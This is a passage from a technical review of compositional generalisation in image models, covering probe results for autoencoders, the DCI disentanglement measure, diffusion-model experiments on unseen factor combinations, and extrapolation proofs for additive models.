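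The group placed probes at the bottleneck, which holds the latents or the message, and at the layers just before and after it. The table gives accuracy and R² on dSprites for an emergent-language model and for a β-VAE with β set to 0, which removes the penalty. "Seen" images were in the autoencoder's training set, though most had no label, and "new" images show unseen combinations.

| Probe reads | β-VAE, seen | β-VAE, new | Language model, seen | Language model, new |
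|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 84.8%, 0.84 | 84.3%, 0.84 | 91.0%, 0.85 | 90.6%, 0.85 |
| At the bottleneck | 70.9%, 0.63 | 71.0%, 0.63 | 39.1%, 0.10 | 38.8%, 0.10 |
| After the bottleneck | 98.7%, 0.71 | 97.9%, 0.74 | 100.0%, 0.98 | 99.9%, 0.98 |

The emergent-language model did best, as long as the probe read the layer after the message. Its advantage on MPI3D grew when the group halved the number of training images.

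Raising β, which increases the pressure towards disentanglement, generally raised the disentanglement scores but lowered the probes' scores on new combinations, which were usually best at β = 0. Xu and colleagues calculated four disentanglement measures for their networks and found no positive relationship with generalisation, except a weak one for a single measure on MPI3D.

The capacity of the bottleneck seems to have mattered more than having a code with one symbol per factor. MPI3D has 100 factor values in total, so seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could describe any image exactly. The emergent-language models did not learn that code, and they generally did better with longer messages or larger vocabularies.

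### What a random split withholds

The seen and new columns of the table are almost identical. Probes could read new images about as well as images from the autoencoder's training set, so the large differences between rows must come from something other than the difficulty of new combinations.

The split explains why new combinations were so easy. Every combination appears once in these datasets, so any image outside the training set is automatically a new combination. But it is usually new only as a whole. For Shapes3D, which Yang and colleagues later split in the same way, a tenth of the dataset is 48,000 training images. There are $4 \times 10 = 40$ pairs of shape and object colour, so each pair appears in about

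$$\frac{48{,}000}{40} = 1{,}200$$

training images. The rarest triples, which combine an angle with two hues, still appear about 32 times each. Even among the 15,000 combinations of an angle with all three hues, only about 3% are missing. What the split reliably withholds is the full combination of six values.

A test image also usually has several near neighbours in the training set. Changing one factor of a Shapes3D image gives $9 + 9 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 14 = 51$ other images. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the training set, so a test image has about five of these neighbours there on average, and the chance that it has none is $0.9^{51}$, or about 0.5%.

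Similarly, a tenth of MPI3D is 103,680 images, and each of the 1,600 pairs of joint angles appears in about 65 of them. The composition split of Schott and colleagues left out most of those pairs. A random split of Shapes3D would put about 1,200 pills of each shade of blue in the training set, whereas the training set for the pill test had none.

A high score on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a network recombines factors, because a network that relies on similar training pictures, as Montero and colleagues' autoencoders did, could also score well.

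### The DCI score

Yang and colleagues measured disentanglement mainly with the DCI score, one of the four measures in the 2022 study. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out its definition. Like the measure that Montero and colleagues used in 2021, it depends on which factors each latent helps to predict. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. With $K$ factors, the score for latent $i$ is

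$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}$$

The best score is 1, and a latent that matters equally for every factor scores 0. The overall score is an average of the $D_i$, weighted by how much each latent contributes to the predictions.

A network can have a DCI score of 0 even if a linear probe can recover every factor exactly. Suppose its two latents are $c_1 = \text{size} + \text{hue}$ and $c_2 = \text{size} - \text{hue}$, with both factors on the same scale. Each latent matters equally for both factors, so the DCI score is 0. A linear probe can still recover the size as $(c_1 + c_2)/2$ and the hue as $(c_1 - c_2)/2$.

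### Turning numbers into vectors

Yang and colleagues started with three models that use one number per factor: FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SAE. SAE is an autoencoder that separates the factors without a penalty. It feeds each latent into the decoder separately to rescale and shift the image features. The fourth model, VCT, already used vectors (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Visual Concepts Tokenization*). Each vector collects information from the image without exchanging any with the others. VCT depends on this isolation, and its DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.88 to 0.01 when the vectors were allowed to exchange information.

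SAE was easy to convert, since the group only had to replace each number with a vector. For VCT they went the other way, adding a small network for each vector that reduces it to one number. The two variational autoencoders also needed new loss terms. In their original form, both maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q(z_i)\Big)$$

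The first two terms are those of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The third, called the total correlation, measures how much the latents depend on one another, and Yang and colleagues set its weight $\gamma$ to 10.

In the vector version, the encoder produces $m$ vectors of length $D$. Each entry has its own mean $\mu_{ij}$, but all the entries of vector $i$ share one variance $\sigma_i$. With a standard bell curve as $p(z)$, the second term becomes

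$$\frac{D}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i,j}\mu_{ij}^2 + \sum_i(\sigma_i - \ln \sigma_i) - m\Big)$$

(The paper prints the constant $m$ with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect training.) Yang and colleagues then drop the factor $D$ at the front, to keep the penalty comparable with the original one. This divides the penalty by $D$, which loosens the bottleneck considerably and has the same effect as setting β to $1/D$, or about 0.016 for vectors of length 64. Xu and colleagues had found that probes did better when β was low, so some of the gain for these two models may come from a weaker penalty. SAE and VCT have no such penalty, so their gains need another explanation.

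For the β-TCVAE, the group could not calculate the exact total correlation between vectors and used an average instead:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z_{\cdot j})\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q(z_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $z_{\cdot j}$ collects the $j$-th entry of every vector. The formula compares only entries at the same position, so two vectors can share information across different positions without penalty. FactorVAE avoids this problem because it estimates dependence with a second network, which learns to distinguish real sets of latents from shuffled ones and, in the new version, receives whole vectors.

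### The results on both datasets

The group followed the 2022 protocol, with a 1:9 random split and linear probes trained on 500 labels, but used Shapes3D instead of dSprites. They trained each model 15 times on each dataset, with five seeds for each of three random splits. The table gives the averages for the one-number version first, then those for the vector version.

| Model | Shapes3D DCI | Shapes3D R² | Shapes3D accuracy | MPI3D DCI | MPI3D R² | MPI3D accuracy |
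|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.32 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.78 |
| SAE | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.55 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.88 |
| VCT | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.39 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.77 |

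The vector version had the higher average in all 16 comparisons of R² and accuracy. Some of the one-number models varied a lot between runs (the R² of the one-number VCT on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.24), but most of the gains are too large and consistent to be due to chance. With vectors of length 256, as in its original design, VCT reached an R² of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90 on Shapes3D.

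But disentanglement, measured by the DCI score, fell in six of the eight comparisons. The clearest case is the β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, whose accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.98 while its DCI score fell from 0.65 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues blame the approximate penalty for the fall. They also write that there is no trade-off between disentanglement and generalisation, and that the better disentangled vector models generalise better. The Shapes3D accuracies do not support this, since the most disentangled vector model, VCT, had the lowest accuracy and the least disentangled, the β-TCVAE, tied for the highest.

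However, among vector models of the same type that differed only in their random seed, the more disentangled runs had higher accuracy, while R² showed no relationship with disentanglement.

Yang and colleagues also showed that either property can occur without the other. They built an artificial code from the true factor values, one number each, and mixed the numbers with a random matrix. The DCI score dropped to 0.18, but R² stayed at 0.99 and accuracy at 1.00. When they left the values separate but rescaled and shifted them differently in the training and test sets, the DCI score was 0.99 but R² was only 0.46.

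The DCI scores of vector models also need some caution. Like the original VCT study, the group first compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. VCT's designers had taken this step from *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (2021). The scores therefore describe the compressed vectors, and a small change in DCI between the two versions of a model means little. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found another problem with DCI. When one factor depends on another, the measure can penalise an encoder that has recovered every factor it kept, because the dependent factor is hard to predict.

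### Does the probe simply have more to read?

Yang and colleagues trained FactorVAE and VCT on Shapes3D with vectors of length 1, 2, 32 and 64. R² and accuracy rose with length up to 32, then fell slightly at 64. They also trained a plain autoencoder with the same total number of latents, from 10 to 640. It has no vectors assigned to factors and no mechanism to separate them, but it also improved with more latents. At equal size, FactorVAE and VCT had better R² than the plain autoencoder but worse accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a wider bottleneck, whether or not the network divides it into one vector per factor.

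A longer code might help a probe just by giving it more numbers, so the group ran two controls. They took the latents of trained one-number models and either repeated each number several times or multiplied it by a random vector. Neither control changed the scores. For FactorVAE, for example, R² stayed at 0.49 and accuracy at 0.48.

These controls show that extra columns alone do not help, but that result was almost guaranteed, because every new column is a multiple of an old one and a linear probe can already rescale its inputs. The controls do not test whether a longer vector helps by holding the same information in a form that a linear probe can use. Suppose that a network codes a camera angle $a$ as the single number $a^3$. Ten copies of $a^3$ are no more useful to linear regression than one, but a vector with entries $a$, $a^2$ and $a^3$ would allow a perfect prediction, even though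 it contains no more information about the angle.

The 2022 results contain a better control. In the β-VAE, the layer after the bottleneck computes its features from only the ten latents, so it cannot contain any information that they lack. Yet moving the probe from the latents to that wider layer raised accuracy on new combinations from 71% to 98%, and R² from 0.63 to 0.74. This gain is similar in size to the one Yang and colleagues reported, but it occurred without a vector code. Because it comes from another dataset, it does not prove that the same thing happened in 2023. It does show that probe scores can rise this much solely because the same information becomes easier for the probe to read.

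Eastwood and colleagues found the same effect on MPI3D with plain autoencoders of different sizes. They measured how well a probe of any size could predict the factors (informativeness) and how little capacity the probe needed to do so (explicitness). The best score on both measures is 1.

| Latents | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
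| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A large probe could recover the factors almost as well from 10 latents as from 500, but simple probes did much better with 500. Eastwood and colleagues find the simple probes' improvement unsurprising, since a larger code gives them more parameters.

Penalised models like FactorVAE probably lose information in a narrow bottleneck, so a wider one may help them in both ways, though neither has much to do with recombination.

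### Are vectors the key?

Yang and colleagues call vectors "the key" in their title, but "one of the keys" in their list of contributions. They base the claim on experiments and prove no theorem to support it. Their results show that vectors are not strictly necessary. The one-number SAE reached an accuracy of 0.90 on Shapes3D with a DCI score of 0.87, and the true factor values, coded as one number each, scored at least 0.99 on everything.

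In later work by the same first author, single numbers gave better disentanglement than vectors on Shapes3D. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, trained an encoder together with a diffusion model that redraws the image. In one design the encoder produced a vector for each factor. In the other it produced one number per factor, which a small network expanded into a 32-dimensional vector. The second design had the higher DCI score (0.97 against 0.90), and the group suggest that reducing each factor to a single number helps to separate it from the others. They did not test unseen combinations.

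Vector models have a mixed record when there are very few labels. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, trained probes on 100 labelled images from MPI3D. VCT scored an R² of 0.09, below all five one-number models, the best of which reached 0.21. But on a visual puzzle task with 500 examples, VCT's accuracy was 0.28, while none of the five exceeded 0.20. The comparison favours the one-number models, because they were trained on pairs of images that differed in only some factors and VCT was not.

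Sun and colleagues' own model, which scored 0.49 on the MPI3D test, spreads every factor over the whole code instead of giving each one a separate block of numbers. It combines a vector for each value with a vector for the factor that value belongs to, then adds up the results. Sums of concept vectors also appear in the features of large recognition models. When the group made the code less spread out, the model's DCI score fell from 0.83 to 0.70. If that result holds more widely, a separate vector for each factor is not the best use of the extra numbers.

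None of these tests withheld a whole range of combinations, unlike the 2022 pill and square tests, which an autoencoder with ten numbers per factor failed. The 2023 claim also led Liang and colleagues to include vector codes in their experiments with blurred spots. With some of those codes, the decoder drew spots correctly just inside the edge of the withheld square, where they overlap the training region, but it failed in the rest of the square with every code.

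That experiment does not contradict the 2023 probe scores, because it tests drawing images from a hand-made code, while the probes read a learned one. A direct test would train the single-number and vector versions of SAE on Shapes3D without blue and purple pills, then compare how well probes read the shape of those pills. SAE would suit this test better than the two variational autoencoders, because switching them to vectors also weakens a penalty.

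## Experiments with image generators trained on partial sets of combinations

The autoencoders in the earlier tests drew each picture in a single pass. A diffusion model draws it in many small steps, and researchers can give it the requested factor values directly, which takes the encoder out of the test. In training, a program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \gamma_t\,\epsilon$, where $t$ sets how noisy the mixture is. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a condition $c$, such as a code for "small blue triangle", and learns to predict the noise by minimising

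$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is its prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts, usually over a few hundred steps. A test of recombination trains the network on some conditions and then requests others.

### Eight coloured shapes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image generators on four of the eight possible combinations of three factors with two values each. The 5,000 training pictures, each 28 × 28 pixels, showed a single shape on a blank background. Each remaining combination's distance from the training set was the number of factors in which it differed from the nearest training combination.

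| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | trained | trained |
| Red triangle | trained | distance 1 |
| Blue circle | trained | distance 1 |
| Blue triangle | distance 1 | distance 2 |

One passage of the paper lists the training set differently, but its other examples fit this table. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the group generated 50 pictures per combination. They used three linear probes to check each picture's shape, colour and size, and counted it as correct only if all three matched the request.

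The model learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, then the small blue triangle. It produced rough shapes and sizes by epoch 4, but until about epoch 10 it drew almost everything in red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. It produced blue for the combinations at distance 1 around epoch 20, and for the small blue triangle only around epoch 40. The order was the same when the group added background colour as a fourth factor, and when they removed the network's attention layers.

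The model eventually drew all the unseen combinations correctly, although shape and size jointly determine the same pixels. The autoencoders of Montero and colleagues failed on combinations of this kind, as did even their decoder that was given the true factor values. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the results differed. For example, Okawa's task has only two shapes, and it was scored by using probes to check factor values, whereas the autoencoders were scored on pixel error.

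### Why success looks sudden

Okawa and colleagues explain the late, steep rise by multiplication. Suppose a model gets each of three factors right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then right in

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or about 51% of pictures. At 50% per factor the joint score is 12.5%, and at 95% it is 86%. Steady progress on each factor therefore produces a joint score that stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly.

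They also give a toy model of learning. If each of $n$ abilities has a probability $p$ of being acquired at every step and is never lost, the probability that the model has all of them by step $t$ is

$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model has a 90% chance of having learned one ability after 45 steps, all of three abilities after 66, and all of ten after 89. The delay grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities, so a model that trains for long enough should gain many combinations in a short period.

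The arithmetic is correct, but it fits the experiment only loosely. Colour was the last factor the generator got right for the small blue triangle. Once shape and size are nearly always correct, the joint score is about equal to the colour score, so multiplication doesn't explain why it rises so sharply. The toy model also treats "make it blue" as a single ability that, once learned, applies to every object, but in the experiment the generator could make large triangles blue about 20 epochs before it could do so for small ones.

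Figures from the 2026 study by Sethi and colleagues allow a rough check of the independence assumption. On unseen pairings of size and shape, their models got the size wrong in about 28% of pictures and the shape wrong in about 6%. If these errors were independent, fewer than 2% of pictures would have both wrong. About 6% did, so nearly every picture with the wrong shape also had the wrong size. These figures pool six training runs, and some of the overlap may come from runs that did poorly on both size and shape.

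Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, offer a different account of the order. They replace image generation with a much simpler task, in which a network must copy its input vector to its output. Each of $s$ training clusters lies along its own axis, at distance $\mu_p$ from the origin and with spread $\sigma_p$. The test point is the sum of the cluster centres. For a one-layer linear network, the loss implies that the error along axis $p$ shrinks as $e^{-a_p t}$, with

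$$a_p = \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}$$

Networks learn a factor sooner if it changes the data more ($\mu_p$) or varies more within the training set ($\sigma_p$). With two clusters at distances 1 and 2 and the same small spread, the network learns the second axis about four times as fast as the first. In deeper networks, the output can also move towards the test point, turn towards the strongest training cluster, and then return. The group predicted that a text-conditioned diffusion model's accuracy on unseen combinations would dip in the same way, and found that it did.

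This explains when an image generator succeeds on the new combination better than why it succeeds. A linear network that copies each axis correctly must also copy their sum, so its success is guaranteed, but an image generator's is not.

### Training sets that mislead the model

Okawa and colleagues also found that a model can generalise incorrectly even when its training set contains every value of size, colour and shape. The set consisted of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. The only small objects were triangles, and when asked for a small circle the model drew a small triangle. Further training with one extra combination did not fix this. When the extra combination was a small circle, the model forgot combinations it had already learned.

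The group also varied the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300, and the model learned to change colour once there were about 10. It needed more large red triangles than that to learn to change shape. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender, smile and hair colour as the factors, the order by distance held only partly. The model generated one unseen combination correctly before it did so for the training combinations, which the group attribute to the gender imbalance in the photographs.

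### Continuous and categorical outputs

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion transformer (DiT) with MaskGIT, which is not a diffusion model. MaskGIT represents a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook and learns to fill in hidden entries by choosing from that codebook. Its output is therefore categorical, while DiT predicts continuous numbers.

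The group then changed one design choice at a time. Giving DiT inputs from a codebook-trained image compressor barely changed its final accuracy. MAR, which fills in hidden patches like MaskGIT but uses a diffusion loss, also handled new combinations well. Accuracy rose sharply when the group kept the hidden patches but replaced the categorical choice with a continuous prediction, a mixture of bell curves, as in a model called GIVT.

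The table gives probe accuracy on the shape, colour and size task. "One new" and "two new" correspond to distances 1 and 2. The sequential models generate each image patch by patch in a fixed order.

| Model and condition | Trained | One new | Two new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, factor values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| MaskGIT, factor values | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| Sequential, continuous output | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |
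| Sequential, categorical output | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| DiT, text | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| DiT, text with factors left out | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

MaskGIT was also worse on trained combinations, but by much less than on two new factors. Changing its learning rate, depth, batch size and training time did not help. The continuous sequential model still failed more than half the time on two new factors, so continuous outputs are not enough. The conditioning information matters at least as much as the output type. When training captions sometimes omitted a factor, DiT did hardly better than MaskGIT on two new factors.

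On Shapes3D, the group trained on 190 combinations of colour, shape and size and tested on the other 50. No training picture showed an indigo, purple or pink sphere, so this test is close to the pill test. DiT scored 100% on every set of unseen combinations. MaskGIT's score fell to 30% for large spheres in those colours.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. For the CelebA combination with two new factors, the group generated 100 faces with each model and found the most similar real photograph for each face. That photograph showed the requested combination for 27 of DiT's faces and 21 of MaskGIT's, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A comparison using the five nearest photographs showed a clearer difference, with 36% for DiT and 16% for MaskGIT.

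Farid and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause, but they suspect that a loss which rewards only the right category lets the network fail to represent the factors separately. As evidence, they trained MaskGIT with a second objective, predicting its own continuous internal features for hidden patches. This improved its accuracy on new combinations but did not close the gap to DiT.

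### What a probe on generated images can miss

Most of these scores come from probes that can only choose among the known values. Such a probe labels even a shapeless blob as a circle or a triangle, and random answers to three two-way questions are all correct one time in eight. The probes also can't distinguish 50 different correct pictures from 50 copies of one.

Farid and colleagues tested their probes by damaging real pictures. The probes still identified all three factors correctly in 91.5% of pictures with a quarter of the image covered, and in 75.5% with moderate noise added. Under the heaviest blur, they identified colour correctly in every picture but shape in none. The group take the falling scores as evidence that the probes are sensitive to poor image quality. This is true for severe damage, but a picture with a piece missing would usually still be scored as correct. The large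 gap between DiT and MaskGIT is probably real, since the group saw the same difference in randomly chosen samples, and only 11.6% of MaskGIT's correct probe decisions were borderline.

Instead of using trained probes, Sethi and colleagues (2026) isolate the object, measure its area and centre, and compare its outline with templates, so an object can fail to match any shape. When they asked a model trained on four factors for a position outside its training range, 65% of the pictures contained a malformed object, which a two-way shape probe would have classified as one of its two shapes.

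Scoring images by fixed rules also produces errors. When the number of objects is not one of the factors, the program scores only the largest object and ignores stray fragments. When the number is a factor, two shapes that touch merge into one outline and fail the shape test, even if each is otherwise well drawn.

### More combinations or more images

Sethi and colleagues used these rules to vary the number of distinct combinations independently of the number of images. In the main comparison, they fixed the training set at about 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours and varied how many of the 32 shape-colour combinations those images covered.

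| Combinations in training | Images of each | Correct on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,875 | 38% |
| 16 | about 940 | 90% |
| 24 | 625 | 100% |

Training on more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve results. With only 8 combinations, the standard deviation across the three runs was as large as the mean. The group then tried up to eight shapes and 16 colours. Every model that saw each shape in at least six combinations on average generated all the unseen combinations correctly. Uselis and colleagues had also found that recognition models benefit more from seeing more combinations than from seeing more images of the same ones.

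Other pairs of factors were harder. The next table shows accuracy on unseen pairings for the weaker factor of each pair at 75% coverage. The nominal share of combinations in training is at the top.

| Pair (factor scored) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape (shape) | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Position and size (size) | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Colour and count (count) | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
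| Size and shape (size) | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count (shape) | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

These models received the same number of images per combination, so those with more combinations also had more images and more training steps. The table therefore shows which pairs are hard but does not isolate the effect of variety. The failure on shape and count is partly due to touching objects, which occurred in 79% of the pictures. For size and shape, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one size, drawn about 8% too large.

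A position outside the training range also reduced accuracy on other factors. Size accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were familiar. An unfamiliar size, however, left position accuracy at 100%.

Six combinations per value is not a general threshold. Okawa's model succeeded after seeing triangles in only one combination, while a model that has seen far more can fail on scenes with two objects. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, argue that the earlier successes came from single objects with continuously varying properties, which cover the range of combinations densely. They used ten-by-ten grids of values, such as the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube, and removed one, three, five or eight diagonals from training, so that each value lost the same number of combinations.

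Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as the group removed more diagonals, even with 100,000 images. The model did best on colour pairs, worse on colour with count, and worst on colour with the direction from one object to another. With half the pairs missing, each value still had five partners. The colour errors were then mostly confusions between similar colours, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but the errors in direction showed no clear pattern. When the group asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together, the model often drew only one, which is worse than a binding error, where both objects would be present.

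### Local scores as an explanation

A theory of when diffusion models recombine correctly starts from the score, the direction in which a noisy picture would have to change to become more probable:

$$s_t(x|c) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x|c)$$

Predicting the noise amounts to estimating this score, up to a known scale. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, considers pictures in which each condition $c_j$ controls its own set of pixels $M_j$, with no overlap between sets. The probability of a picture is then a product:

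$$p(x|c_1,\dots,c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}}|\emptyset)\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j}|c_j)$$

where "rest" means the pixels that no active condition controls. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. At a pixel in $M_j$, the gradient of every other term is zero, so the score there depends only on condition $c_j$ and the other pixels in $M_j$. Noise is added to each pixel separately, so this remains true at every noise level. Bradley proves the converse as well: if the scores are local in this sense, the distribution is such a product.

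A network that has learned local scores can therefore draw a new combination by solving a problem in each region that it has already encountered in training. The theorem does not show that training will produce local scores, so Bradley tested this on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects at specified locations. A model that received the locations as a grid could place up to seven objects, while one that received them as a list could place no more than three. A third model, given the location of only one object per training picture, could place two. The criterion is lenient, since a model needs to succeed only some of the time. The first model had local scores and the other two did not. When Bradley rebuilt the network to force its scores to be local, both failing set-ups reached nine objects with the same training pictures. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because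 only the architecture changed.

The assumption of separate pixels closely matches what Montero and colleagues call non-interactive combinations, such as floor and wall colour. It does not cover the shape, size and colour of a single object, so it does not explain Okawa's result. Bradley extends the theorem to cases where some reversible transformation gives each factor its own features. Whether a network finds such a transformation must again be tested by experiment.

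Local structure also matters when researchers combine scores after training. To draw a room with a couch and a painting, they can add the scores for "couch" and "painting" and subtract the score for an empty room. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that such sums compose correctly under a certain condition. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026), Soiffer, Squires and colleagues show that this condition may not be enough in practice, because the proof assumes exact scores and a network learns those only where it has data. A new combination may lie where there is almost no data.

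One experiment tested adding scores on two-dimensional clouds of points, whose exact scores can be calculated. The factors were fully separate, so adding scores was the right method. With exact scores, the distance between the generated points and the correct ones was 0.11. With scores learned from 10,000 examples, it was 0.39 when the target lay outside the bulk of the training data, compared with 0.07 in a similar test where the target lay inside it. A correction meant to improve sampling increased the distance from 0.39 to 2.82 because it amplified the mistakes in the learned scores.

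The group repeated the test with generated pictures of rooms, where fewer than 2% of the training pictures for each condition showed both objects. In the samples they show, a couch and a painting, which occupy different parts of the room, sometimes appeared together, but a couch and a coffee table, which would take up the same floor space, never did.

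## Proofs for the case where the factors are given

The rule for combining diffusion scores by adding two and subtracting a third is one case of a simple identity that underlies most proofs of compositional generalisation. The proofs that follow assume that the true factor values are given, so they only have to show that a model which fits the training combinations must also get the others right. Learning the factors from unlabelled images requires further assumptions.

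### Three combinations fix the fourth

Suppose that a quantity depends on two factors and is a sum of one part for each, so that $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. Then, for any two values of each factor,

$$f(a',b') = f(a',b) + f(a,b') - f(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is $g(a') + h(b) + g(a) + h(b') - g(a) - h(b)$, which simplifies to $g(a') + h(b')$. An additive model that matches the truth on three of the combinations must therefore match it on the fourth, whatever $g$ and $h$ are. The model need not recover $g$ and $h$ themselves, because adding 5 to $g$ and subtracting 5 from $h$ changes no output.

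To apply this to pixels, take pictures with a pill on the left and a cube on the right, each either red or blue, against a black background. The training set lacks the picture in which both are blue. A pixel's colour is a triple of red, green and blue values. At a pixel inside the pill, the pictures with a blue pill and red cube, a red pill and blue cube, and two red objects give

$$(0,0,255) + (255,0,0) - (255,0,0) = (0,0,255)$$

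which is blue, as it should be. The same calculation works inside the cube.

Now put a single object in the middle and try to predict a blue pill from a red pill, a blue cube and a red cube. Where the two shapes overlap, the rule again gives blue. But at a pixel that the cube covers and the pill does not, it gives

$$(0,0,0) + (0,0,255) - (255,0,0) = (-255,0,255)$$

although the right answer is black. The shape and colour of one object do not add up in pixel space, so the identity offers no guarantee for the pill test that the autoencoders failed. It does apply to floor and wall colour, where Montero and colleagues' networks did much better.

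The argument extends to any number of factors. If every pixel were a sum of one term per factor, one picture and all the pictures that differ from it in a single factor would determine the rest. For Shapes3D that is $1 + 51 = 52$ pictures out of 480,000. Fifteen pictures can show every value of every factor, but they would not be enough, because an additive function of these six factors has 52 unknowns for each colour channel of each pixel. Shapes3D is not additive, since the object's shape, size and hue all affect the same pixels.

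### How the training combinations must connect

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a version of this that also covers imperfect fits. Their models have the form $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own factor and the output is a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel. Let $e$ be the difference between any two such models, $P$ the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution. Dong and Ma's central quantity is the largest possible ratio between the average of $e^2$ in the test and its average in training:

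$$\tau = \sup_{e} \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^2]}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}$$

If one of the two models is the truth and the other is the trained model, $e$ is the trained model's error. Its squared error on the test distribution is then at most $\tau$ times its squared error on the training distribution.

In the smallest case, three of four combinations are equally common in training and the fourth is the test. Errors of $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ on the training combinations produce an error of $e_1 + e_2 - e_3$ on the fourth. If each training error has size 1, the worst case is $e_1 = e_2 = 1$ and $e_3 = -1$. The error on the fourth combination is then 3, so its squared error is nine times that on each training combination, and the ratio $\tau$ is 9.

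For two factors with any number of separate values, Dong and Ma prove that

$$\tau \le \frac{2}{\lambda_2}\,\max_{i,t} \frac{Q(x_i = t)}{P(x_i = t)}$$

The maximum is finite only if every value in the test also occurs in training. The number $\lambda_2$ measures how well the training combinations connect. It is an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes a graph with a dot for each value of each factor and a link between two dots if those values occur together in training. $\lambda_2$ is above zero exactly when a path of links joins every dot to every other. In the four-combination example, $\lambda_2$ is 1/2, which gives a bound of 12, compared with the true ratio of 9.

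A training set can include every value and still fail this condition. For example, cubes and spheres might appear only in red and yellow, and pills only in blue and green. A model could then add any amount to its output for pills and subtract the same amount for blue and green. Its training predictions would not change, but it would get red pills and blue cubes wrong. Adding one picture of a red pill to the training set would link the two groups, because the same shift would then change a training prediction.

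For factors that vary continuously, Dong and Ma assume that each factor has the same distribution in training and test, and that every pair of factors follows a two-dimensional bell curve. With $d$ factors, the bound is then

$$\tau \le \frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the factors' correlation matrix. For two factors with correlation $\rho$, this comes to $2/(1-|\rho|)$, which is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 but 200 at 0.99. If larger objects are always redder in training, the guarantee disappears altogether. Another version replaces the single factors with two blocks of factors, which can interact freely within each block. It requires all the factors to follow a joint bell curve, and the proof does not extend to three blocks.

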